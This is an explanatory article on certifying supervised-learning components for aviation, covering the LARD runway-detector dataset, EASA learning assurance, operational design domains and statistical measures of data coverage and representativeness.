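# Supervised learning for aviation functions: training data, label quality and performance in unseen flight conditions

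## How a model is trained for a flight function, and who judges it

Supervised learning is a way of building a computer program from examples. Engineers gather many inputs, attach the right answer to each, and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical formula until its outputs come close to those answers. Aviation companies use it for tasks that a pilot does at a glance but nobody can write down as rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image. They also use it to approximate exact calculations that take too much computing power on board. Before such a program can fly in a certified aircraft, an aviation authority has to accept the evidence for it. In the European Union that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and in the United States it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both agencies built their methods around software that people write line by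 line, and are still adapting them to supervised learning.

### Learning from labelled examples

A runway detector, for example, is a function that takes a colour image from a forward-facing camera and returns the centre, width and height of a box around the runway, plus a confidence score. The computer processes the image as a list of numbers, about three million for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The function's parameters, or weights, are adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine which box it returns for a given image. For every training image, a person or a program has supplied the box that the function should return. This box is called the label, or ground truth.

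Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, and the loss function ℓ provides it. For a detector it typically adds a penalty for a misplaced box to a penalty for a missed or invented runway. Over n training images x with labels y, the average loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and f_θ for the function they define. Calculus gives the gradient ∇L, which tells how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. The procedure then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

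θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, the computer calculates each step from a small batch of images and repeats the process many thousands of times. Nothing in this arithmetic is specific to runways, so the model can learn any regularity in the images that lowers the loss, whether it is the white markings at the runway threshold or the way one simulator draws grass.

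A function with millions of parameters can come close to memorising its training images, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of it (with different architectures or stopping points, for example), and judge the final version on the test set. They can't use the validation set for that final judgement because they chose the version by its validation score, and part of that score is luck. Airlines and regulators want to know the expected error in operation. The difference between that error and the training error is called the generalisation gap. A test set can only estimate this gap, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble those the camera will capture in operation.

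### A runway detector and its public data

Most prior work on vision-based landing comes without published models or code, but one large data set, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), is open to anyone. It comes from a French group at the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, Airbus, Thales, the aerospace laboratory ONERA and the defence procurement agency DGA. Its second version, which Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) present in *LARD 2.0*, holds about 110,000 images of runways at 260 of the world's busiest airports. All the images are computer-rendered, using three virtual globes that drape satellite photographs over terrain (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The developers planned 30 views of each of some 980 runways from each of the five sources, or close to 150,000 images, but discarded roughly a quarter, for instance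 because the viewpoint lay inside a hillside or the runway markings were missing. They assigned about half the airports to training and half to testing, so that no runway in the test images appeared in training.

The detector is the first of three stages. The system crops the image around the box, and a second stage finds the runway's edges and four corners. The third calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from them using geometry, which needs no machine learning. A detector error affects the later stages, because a box in the wrong place leaves no corners to find. Bougacha and colleagues took this design from the company Daedalean, whose visual landing guidance system EASA also uses as a worked example in its 2024 concept paper.

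Other flight functions differ from this one mainly in where the labels come from:

- Traffic detection finds other aircraft in camera images, and its labels mark where those aircraft were. Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train such a system, according to an industry interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*.
- Some collision-avoidance systems look up their advice in very large precomputed tables. A small network can learn to reproduce the table, which then supplies as many exact labels as anyone wants.
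- Air-data estimation infers airspeed from other sensors, for use when a probe ices up. Readings from healthy probes on recorded flights serve as labels.
- Engine-life prediction estimates how much use remains in an engine or a part. Here labels are scarce, because the true answer emerges only once the part has worn out or failed.

### Why tracing code to requirements falls short

Developers of conventional airborne software follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), a standard that both authorities accept. They write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. The process is good at catching unintended functions because developers must justify or remove any code that serves no requirement or that no test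 reaches.

With a neural network, only the top of this chain holds. A requirement can still state how accurately the detector must find the runway. But the code that runs the network is a generic routine of multiplications and additions, and would look much the same if the network did a different task. The weights determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can say which requirement any one weight fulfils. Coverage, which is meant to show that testing was thorough, doesn't do so here. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

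A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE examined the existing standards for this problem and published its gap analysis in 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, the committee found the traditional methods insufficient on their own. DO-178C still applies to an ordinary bug in the multiplication routine, but the traditional methods miss errors that enter through the training examples, such as a systematically misplaced label or a lack of short runways. EASA (2026) concluded in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it. The evidence therefore has to cover both.

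### Three kinds of unseen condition

Evidence from data may not hold for conditions that the data did not contain. "Unseen" can mean several things, which are easier to sort by the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges and combinations of conditions for which developers design the learned component. For LARD v2, the ODD is roughly an approach within a defined cone in good weather.

The mildest kind of unseen condition is a new case inside the ODD, such as an airport that was missing from the detector's training data, viewed at a distance and in light that the data did cover. Supervised learning is meant to handle such cases, and a well-made test set can measure how well it does. LARD's split by airport creates this situation.

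Developers make no claim about how a model performs outside the ODD, for example when snow covers the runway or the aircraft banks more steeply than they allowed for. An ordinary detector has no built-in way to reject such an image and may return a box with a high score. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and tested it on 8,178 runways just beyond, where at least one parameter exceeded its normal range but stayed within twice the limit. It found 4,632 of them. A success rate of just over half is far too low to rely on, but high enough for a few good trials to give a false impression. Protection therefore has to come from operating limits or from a monitor, a separate function that can reject the model's input or output.

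The third kind is a change in something that the ODD doesn't list, and it is the hardest to guard against. When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector on X-Plane images alone, it did well on new X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources. The airports, aircraft positions and weather all came from the same ODD, but the images looked different, including the textures and the modelling of the runway, and the ODD has no parameter for that. A shortage of images is an unlikely explanation, because the five sources are of broadly similar size and the detector trained only on Google Earth images did best of the single-source models. Training on four sources brought performance close to that of training on all five, so variety helps. But the test images came from the same five programs, and a real camera would be another source. In service, a replacement lens or a new style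 of runway paint might cause the same kind of change. Checking the aircraft's distance and angle and the weather against the ODD would not detect any of these changes.

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions that produced the data and those met in operation. An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything the training data represent, but it can still lie well inside the ODD, as in the X-Plane case.

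### Learning assurance and the W

EASA addresses the gap in the old standards with learning assurance. This is a set of planned activities to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the component performs, generalises and withstands disturbance as required. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, treats learning assurance as the counterpart of development assurance for traditional software.

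EASA uses a W-shaped development process for learned components. It adds a second V to the conventional one, in which requirements and design run down the left arm and verification runs up the right. In the first V, developers write the component's requirements and ODD, set requirements for the data, collect and label the data, and train the model. They then check the data against those requirements and use independent data to check the trained model against its targets. In the second V, they move the frozen model to the aircraft's more limited hardware, and must document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. Finally, they verify the model in its equipment and against the system requirements.

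### The standing of the rules

EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 02*, of March 2024, is the most detailed finished text. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and it consists largely of numbered objectives, such as DM-07 on checking data. It is not law, and EASA states in the text that it is not yet definitive guidance and does not guarantee approval. It takes effect for an individual project when EASA invokes it in a Certification Review Item, a document for settling a novel question with an applicant. Werner (2026) observes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting the objectives, which leaves much for the applicant to work out. Aviation grades components by the harm that their failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) down to E (none), and Bezzecchi and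 colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. A detector that only advises the pilot may be acceptable under that limit, but one that guides the aircraft to touchdown in fog with no backup very probably would not be.

*Proposed Issue 03* followed on 3 June 2026. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. In September EASA still listed it as a proposed issue, so it carries less weight than the earlier Issue 02.

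Rulemaking began on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in which EASA proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act has limited direct application to civil aviation and relies on the sector's own legislation to take up its requirements. The proposal is not binding and is deliberately generic. A second NPA is to add the framework to the rules for each aviation domain, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, gave 2026 as the planned date. EASA's September 2026 paper to Asia-Pacific regulators lists the first notice among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second. That same month Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency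 as moving toward domain-specific requirements.

Industry's own standard is also late. The joint committee is writing it under two numbers, SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. Slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to level C. To have regulatory standing, the published standard would also need both authorities to formally recognise it as a means of compliance, as they do DO-178C.

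The FAA, by contrast, had published a roadmap in 2024 but still had no detailed rules for machine learning as of 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It settles novel questions case by case in Issue Papers, starting with low-risk functions such as a Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising levels, and it limits first approvals to models that stay fixed once deployed. It is also concerned that ED-324 focuses on the development process and gives too little attention to evaluating the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

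The disagreement is real, because a careful process can still produce a poor model, and good test results mean little if the test data are poor. The two authorities do have similar data requirements, though. Both want evidence that the examples cover the whole domain of valid inputs, which an applicant can supply only after defining that domain.

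## Defining the flight conditions the model must handle

Engineers define the flight conditions first for the whole system and then for the learned component. Aviation engineers have long recorded the conditions in which a product must work, and EASA now wants a more formal version of that record, called the operational domain (OD). For Daedalean's landing system, the OD covers general aviation aircraft that approach hard-surface runways in daylight and in weather good enough to fly by sight, with a forward-looking camera as the only external sensor. Engineers who collect training images need more detail, such as how far away the runway may be, how steeply the aircraft may bank, and how much vibration may blur the picture. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD to the level of detail that the model's designers need.

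### From the system's domain to the component's

Under objective DA-03 of Issue 02, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature, rain or dust. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude or roll angle. System health parameters specify whether the component must keep working after a sensor fails or a part wears, a requirement that is easy to forget when all the training data come from equipment in good order.

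Engineers then give each parameter a range and record where that range depends on another parameter's value. They also add parameters that matter only to the sensor. For a camera, EASA lists brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. These may have no counterpart in the OD, because aircraft specifications don't include image contrast. Other parameters, such as weather or season, have no natural numerical scale in an image, so engineers define them in words.

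The ODD's ranges are often narrower than those of the OD. An applicant may limit the model to the conditions in which it meets its requirements, for example by allowing less cloud than the aircraft may fly in. A lack of data can also force an applicant to narrow the ranges. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a take-off function must work down to 1,300 feet below sea level, but its model covers only sea level and above because too few recorded take-offs started lower. The aircraft will still meet the conditions the model leaves out, so conventional software, an operating limit or the pilot has to deal with them. EASA also lets applicants stop refining the ODD once the model reaches its performance targets. This is practical, but an applicant could reach a target by cutting out the difficult conditions. Tracing the ODD back to the OD guards against this, since every cut shows up as a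 gap between the two ranges.

Designers occasionally make a parameter's range wider in the ODD than in the OD. If the system permits 10 degrees of roll near the runway, they might set the ODD limit at 15 degrees so that the model's training extends past the operating limit. EASA treats this as an exception, made for one or a few parameters to improve performance.

Objective DA-07 then calls for a review by experts who integrate the affected system and experts who develop the learned component. They check that the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete, including those described in words, and that the domain still matches the component's intended function. EASA gives no procedure for checking completeness. Werner has proposed processes and a formal notation for specifying both domains, which should make a wrong range or a broken link easier to find. A missing parameter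 is harder to spot because the reviewers have to think of it.

### The LARD approach volume in full

LARD v2 shows what a finished set of ranges looks like. Bougacha and colleagues cover the part of the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. The aircraft's direction from the threshold may differ from the runway's centreline by up to 3 degrees on either side. Its vertical path angle must lie between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, measured from a point on the centreline 305 m beyond the threshold. If d is the distance before the threshold, y the sideways offset and h the height, all in metres, the permitted positions satisfy

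|y| ≤ d · tan 3°

(d + 305) · tan 1.8° ≤ h ≤ (d + 305) · tan 5.2°

At 6,000 m the aircraft may therefore be up to 314 m to either side and between 198 m and 574 m high. At 280 m it must be within 15 m of the centreline and between 18 m and 53 m high. Pitch may range from 15 degrees nose-down to 5 degrees nose-up throughout. The limits on roll and yaw (here the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's) tighten as the aircraft gets closer:

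| Distance before threshold | Roll limit | Yaw limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | ±30° | ±24° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | ±15° | ±24° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | ±10° | ±18.5° |

DA-03 covers this kind of dependency. A roll of 20 degrees is inside the ODD at 5,000 m but outside it at 3,000 m. If an engineer recorded only the overall ranges, 280 to 6,000 m and up to 30 degrees of roll, 43% of the resulting rectangle of combinations would lie outside the real ODD.

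The camera partly explains the outer limit. Each image is 1,024 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, so a runway 45 m wide takes up about seven pixels at 6,000 m and about 140 at 280 m. Bougacha and colleagues chose the image size so that runways would still be recognisable at the outer limit. The appropriate range might be longer with a sharper camera or shorter with a blurred lens.

The first version of LARD used a looser volume, which led to unrealistic landings, and covered only airports with a single runway. The second version includes airports with two or more runways, which handle 80% of commercial traffic. Whether a runway is inside the ODD now depends on the aircraft's position relative to that runway, so a single image can show some runways inside the ODD and others outside it. Suppose an aircraft makes a normal approach along the centreline of one runway, with a parallel runway 300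 m to the side. At 6,000 m, the second runway is 2.9 degrees off and inside the ODD. At 3,000 m it is 5.7 degrees off and at 2,000 m 8.5 degrees, both beyond the limit.

Runways beyond the limits but within twice their values fall in a band that the developers call the "Extended ODD". The parallel runway is in this band at 3,000 m and outside it by 2,000 m. The band also prevents small differences in position or angle from deciding whether the model's answer counts as correct, as they would with a hard boundary. The five image sources place the same runway a few metres apart, so an aircraft near the boundary can be inside the ODD in one source and outside it in another. Rolling and then pitching changes an aircraft's yaw relative to the runway, so three angles that were each within limits when the generator drew them may not be in the final pose. Developers can also use the runways in the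 band as extra training examples.

The ODD leaves out night, bad weather and runways without the white threshold stripes. The weather limit is due more to the tools than to any operational need, because some of the five image sources can't render night or bad weather and the developers wanted comparable images from all of them. They started with the 300 busiest airports in the world and dropped 40 whose satellite pictures were too poor. The ODD would be too narrow a specification for Daedalean's system, since general aviation pilots use many small airfields that LARD does not contain. It also leaves out the final seconds of the landing.

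### Seven kinds of data point

Once the limits exist, engineers can sort any data point by where it lies relative to them. Kaakai and colleagues define seven categories for the joint committee's future standard and illustrate them with the take-off function. Its model accepts speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Where the point lies | Take-off example |
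|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Within the ODD, with two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | At a combination of limits that the function is not meant to handle | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no airport has a runway |
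| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Really outside, but apparently inside because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, after a scaling error turns the altitude into 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside according to the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data contain |

A point's category depends on whether it is judged against the domain of the model or that of the component around it. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component, which must keep that input away from the model and handle it some other way. An outlier can also expose a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so an airline that flew them would soon produce points beyond the limit. The developer would then have to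 exclude cargo aircraft or extend the range to about Mach 0.5.

Inliers and novelties are more dangerous than outliers because they pass a check against the ODD. Suppose a runway image shows a bank of 29 degrees at 1,000 m, well outside LARD's limits. If one program stores the angle as 0.5 radians and another reads it as 0.5 degrees, the image enters the training set as an approach with the wings almost level. Independent measurements can expose this kind of error. With a novelty, the data are correct but the ODD omits a relevant parameter, such as air temperature in the take-off example. The same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air, so the model receives an input that looks normal and returns an answer suited to different conditions.

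Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring in flight may not catch novelties, since engineers who could detect the relevant feature would already have made it a parameter. This is convincing for a monitor that checks the listed parameters, but less so for one that compares a whole image with the training images, because that comparison doesn't require engineers to have identified the feature that changed. They acknowledge that a monitor may detect the effects of a novelty if the model's output leaves its plausible range.

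### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts can usually set the range of a single parameter, but dependencies are harder to write down, especially those that involve weather. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) therefore tried to work backwards from data. The method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treats each recorded condition as a point x whose coordinates are the parameter values. Around every recorded point xᵢ that belongs to the ODD, it places a bell-shaped function

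αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the bell along each parameter. The method calculates it from the spacing between neighbouring points, so an isolated record gets a narrow bell. It then combines all N bells into one score between 0 and 1:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A condition counts as inside the operational design domain (ODD) if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some valid records and decide what share of valid records they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also have records that must stay outside the ODD, the method narrows the bell-shaped curves nearest to those records until each record scores below the threshold.

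Tests of this method used two experimental versions of a collision-avoidance function, one that advises on climbing and descending and one that advises on turning. Both have a known ODD, so the derived region could be checked against it. The region was derived from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one, with an allowance for wrongly excluding 10% of records. More than 99% of the test conditions inside the derived region were also inside the true ODD, compared with 79% of all test conditions for the vertical version and 74% for the horizontal one. But the region contained only 59% of the valid test conditions in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal one. Half the test conditions were small variations on recorded states, so the region probably misses an even larger share of the whole ODD.

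A simpler way to enclose the data is a convex hull, which is like a skin stretched around all the points, so it also covers any holes between them. When Christensen and colleagues removed a block of conditions from the vertical data, the hull still accepted 55% of test points in the gap. The bell-shaped functions accepted 4% of them, and about half a percent after the researchers marked the block as forbidden.

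These results largely confirm the objection that such a method can only describe recorded conditions. Recognition rates were low because the recordings did not cover large parts of the valid domain. Christensen and colleagues also concede that an unsafe condition in the data stays inside the domain if nobody has marked it. A domain derived from airline approaches would probably omit a 25-degree bank at 5,000 m, which LARD includes but crews seldom fly. It would include badly flown approaches that happened to end well. The 10% figure depends on future conditions resembling the recorded ones, and the researchers did not test what happens when they differ. The method also cannot discover a parameter that is missing from the recordings, so it offers no protection against novelties.

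It is more useful for checking the ODD that experts define. Flights outside that ODD suggest that a range is too narrow or a dependency is wrong, and parts of the ODD with no flights show where there is little evidence. Christensen and colleagues recommend it in this supporting role and do not claim that the result proves safety.

### Why nobody can list every background

For the take-off function, adding temperature might complete the list of conditions, but there is no prospect of a complete list for a camera image. LARD's scenario file specifies the airport and runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, the date and time, and the image's size and field of view. It doesn't describe the roads, fields, roofs and shadows that fill most of the picture, or the rendering style that made the X-Plane detector do poorly on other sources. The detectors that Bougacha and colleagues trained on ArcGIS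 and Bing Maps worked reasonably well on each other's images, since both sources are flat. The results were different on images from Flight Simulator and Google Earth, which have three-dimensional scenery. The researchers could give this explanation after seeing the scores, but it would have been difficult to write the distinction between flat and three-dimensional scenery into the ODD beforehand.

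Adding more parameters does not solve the problem. Even a list of a thousand background features would omit any that its writers had not thought of. Just twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether a motorway runs parallel to the runway or water lies beside it, give about a million combinations, roughly nine times the number of images in LARD. Methods for proving that data cover an ODD work best on short lists of numerical parameters, and *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the vertical collision-avoidance function as its case study.

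Developers can still describe backgrounds in broad terms, such as coast, city or snow-free farmland, and use those terms to decide where to collect images. Within each category, they have to sample images from many airports and claim only that the detector works at airports like those. This claim is statistical and depends on how they chose the airports. LARD uses busy airports with good satellite pictures, so results on it provide little evidence about performance at a hill airstrip bordered by grass, even if the aircraft's distance, angles and weather fall within the ODD.

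Some gaps in the ODD will appear only in testing or in service. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to respond by adding parameters or changing ranges. After each change, engineers need to check again whether the existing data cover the ODD.

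## Measuring whether the data cover those conditions

After defining the ODD, developers set what EASA calls data quality requirements (DQRs) and measure how well the data meet them. The two hardest requirements to check are that the data cover the whole ODD and that they contain its conditions in the right proportions.

### Writing the requirements

Objective DA-04 of Issue 02 requires the applicant to write data quality requirements (DQRs) for all data used in training, testing and verification. EASA wants them to cover at least the data's origin, labelling, format, accuracy, resolution, completeness, representativeness and relevance to the intended use, along with protection against corruption and the independence of the three data sets. EASA suggests starting from ED-76A, a standard for aeronautical data, and working through these points for each operating parameter.

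The applicant chooses the values. A requirement that the data "be representative" is of little use without a number, because no data set could clearly fail it. For the runway detector, a list that someone could check might look like this (the figures are only illustrations):

| Property | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The recorded aircraft position is within 3 m of the true one |
| Origin | Each image record names the camera or rendering program and its version |
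| Timeliness | The runway markings in the image match those in use today |
| Completeness | For every pair of pose parameters, in ten bins each, the test set has at least 50 poses per cell |
| Representativeness | The share of poses in each distance band is within a tenth of the prescribed share |
| Independence | No airport supplies images to both the training set and the test set |

EASA expects stricter data quality requirements (DQRs) where a failure would do more harm. For a low-criticality function, for example, it might accept some overlap between the test set and the training and validation sets. It also wants applicants to set requirements for choosing and verifying statistical methods before applying them. Otherwise, an applicant could look at the data first and usually find a test that the data pass.

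### Why completeness and representativeness conflict

Completeness measures how fully the data cover the conditions in the ODD and their combinations, and representativeness measures how closely the data follow the distribution prescribed for the ODD. EASA expects applicants to check both in the training, validation and test sets, which is difficult because some conditions are much rarer than others.

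Suppose that beyond 4,500 m, where LARD permits up to 30 degrees of bank, only one operational image in a thousand shows a bank steeper than 20 degrees. A random sample of 10,000 such images would contain about ten of them, while a set of the same size spread evenly over the permitted range would contain about 3,300. Suppose also that the detector misses 1% of runways at bank angles up to 20 degrees and 20% at steeper ones. Its overall miss rate would be 7.3% on the even set and 1.0% on the operational sample. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often an airline would see a miss, but it barely reflects the high miss rate at steep bank angles, and ten images are too few to measure that rate.

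EASA describes representative data as sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" and independently, without specifying which distribution is right. An applicant who prescribes an even distribution removes the conflict, but the test score then no longer estimates the error in operation. It is safer to keep two test sets, one that follows operational frequencies and one that has enough examples of rare combinations of conditions, and to report their results separately. Developers can also give rare examples more weight, which affects training as well.

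### Counting poses in cells

The most direct way to check completeness is to divide each operating parameter into bins and count the data points in every combination of bins. With two parameters, the combinations form squares on a chart, and with more they form what EASA calls hypercubes. If a square or hypercube is empty, the dataset has no data for that combination.

LARD v2 has six pose parameters: distance, sideways angle, vertical path angle, pitch, roll and yaw. Dividing each into ten bins gives one million cells. Measuring roll and yaw as fractions of the limit at each distance keeps every cell inside the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues planned 30 views of each of about 980 runways, or some 29,400 poses. Even if no two poses shared a cell, they would fill only 2.9% of the cells. Rendering each pose in five programs produces more images but fills no further cells. Developers sampling at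 random would need about 14 million poses to put at least one in every cell.

Ten bins are still fairly coarse. Equal distance bins would be 572 m wide, so the nearest one would run from 280 m to 852 m. Across that bin, the apparent width of a 45 m runway shrinks from about 140 pixels to 47, so a detector could work at one end and fail at the other. At the far end of the approach, the apparent width hardly changes within a bin. Bins of equal ratio, each ending about 36% farther from the runway than it starts, would suit a camera better.

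In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at DLR try to make such counting manageable. They merge related parameters, work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and then divide the rest into bins. Every remaining cell must contain at least one data point. They tried this on the vertical collision-avoidance function, whose five inputs gave 55,296,000 cells.

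Two simplifications removed 99.7% of those cells. The researchers ignored the previous advisory, and they represented the other aircraft's climb rate by a single value because it always flew level in their scenarios. That left 192,000 cells. They then removed states in which the aircraft could no longer come dangerously close. With τ seconds until closest approach, the largest altitude difference that still mattered was

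h_max = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s · τ)

where 100 ft is the separation that counts as a near collision and 53.3 ft/s is the aircraft's maximum climb or descent rate. With ten seconds left, a difference of more than 633 ft was therefore irrelevant. After they had also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, 76,416 cells remained.

The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so low figures were to be expected, but they show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. Many rows came from the same few kinds of manoeuvre. The list of empty cells is useful because engineers can turn them into new scenarios to simulate.

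Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which follows from the aircraft's maximum climb rate. It is less convincing for the exclusion of aircraft that are moving apart, because a faulty network might tell the pilot to reverse direction and so create a conflict. Holding the other aircraft level also leaves climbing and descending traffic untested.

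They acknowledge that one data point is enough to mark a cell as covered, whether or not the network gave the right advice there. Covering the inputs evenly also doesn't guarantee that the network's learned features are covered evenly, because the network may represent two very different inputs in almost the same way.

### Pairs and larger combinations

If nobody can fill all the cells, developers can settle for covering smaller combinations. EASA's objective LM-16 anticipates that the evaluation of the trained model will cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 cells, which makes 1,500 in total. Every pose lands in one cell of each pair, so LARD's 29,400 poses give an average of 294 per cell. The averages fall quickly for larger combinations:

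| Parameters combined | Cells | Average poses per cell | Share filled if poses are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 294 | Practically all |
| 3 | 20,000 | 29 | Practically all |
| 4 | 150,000 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 2.9% |

The same data set therefore appears to have excellent coverage by one measure and almost none by another. The test set alone, with about half the airports, would have half these averages.

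Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three or more conditions at once. Suppose the detector loses the runway only when the aircraft is far away, steeply banked and low on the approach path. The data could include poses with each pair of these conditions but none with all three. A random set as large as LARD would probably include some poses with all three, but the pairwise criterion doesn't require any. Known constructions from combinatorics cover all 1,500 pairwise cells with 121 poses, which reach at most 12% of the three-way cells. A DQR should therefore set a minimum count per cell and, where engineers suspect an interaction, specify the larger combination.

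This calculation leaves out the runway. Each runway has at most 30 poses, so it can fill no more than 30 of the 100 cells for any pair of parameters. Adding the runway as a seventh parameter and combining it with each pose parameter gives 58,800 more cells, with an average of three poses each. LARD therefore covers widely varied poses across all airports combined, but it has little data on how the detector performs with varied poses at any one airport.

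### Coverage without fixed bins

Bins also create artificial edges, so researchers have looked for measures that don't use bins. A second paper by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, reviews a 2024 study by Hirschle and colleagues of how coverage could guide the generation of synthetic data. Hirschle's group examined the convex hull, whose size does not change when new points land inside it, and the volume filled by spheres drawn around each data point. The sphere measure depends heavily on the chosen radius and can give more than 100% coverage, presumably because spheres near the boundary extend outside the domain.

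Hirschle and colleagues then proposed two measures of their own. The more promising uses a kernel density estimate, which replaces each of the n data points with a small smooth bump K and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(x − xᵢ)

A low p(x) indicates a region with little data, where a simulator could add more. According to Stefani and colleagues, this measure works better with many parameters than the geometric measures do.

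The width of the bumps still matters, because narrow bumps make every gap between points look like a hole and wide ones smooth over real holes. The problem grows with the number of parameters. With six, a cube-shaped window that covers just 1% of the volume spans 46% of each parameter's range. An estimate from 29,400 poses can therefore find a large region with little data, such as steep banks in general, but will smooth over a hole confined to a narrow combination of conditions.

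### Comparing the data with a prescribed distribution

Representativeness needs a target distribution to compare the data with. For single parameters, such as altitude or image brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. The chi-square test compares the count Oᵢ in each bin with the count expected from the prescribed share pᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

A large value is evidence that the data do not follow the target. EASA and Collins Aerospace used this test, among others, in a 2023 study on predicting how much useful life a part has left. They found that it could reject data that looked like a good match for the target.

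The result depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose each of ten distance bins should hold 10% of the poses, but five hold 10.2% and five hold 9.8%. For 29,400 poses, χ² is 11.8, below the usual limit of 16.9, so the data pass. For 1.97 million poses in the same proportions, χ² is 788 and the data fail, although the mismatch is trivial. A small set can also pass when its proportions are far from the intended ones.

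Stefani and colleagues ran into the first problem with their collision-avoidance data. Time to closest approach was almost perfectly evenly distributed, as they had prescribed, but the chi-square test rejected an even distribution for every number of bins they tried. The test also assumes independent samples, and successive rows from one simulated encounter are far from independent, which probably contributed to the rejections.

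The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids bins by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the target. At the usual 5% level, the permitted gap is about 1.36/√n. That is 0.8 percentage points for 29,400 poses and 0.1 for 1.97 million, so here too a large dataset can fail because of a very small mismatch. The test is also least sensitive at the extremes of a range, where the rare conditions usually lie.

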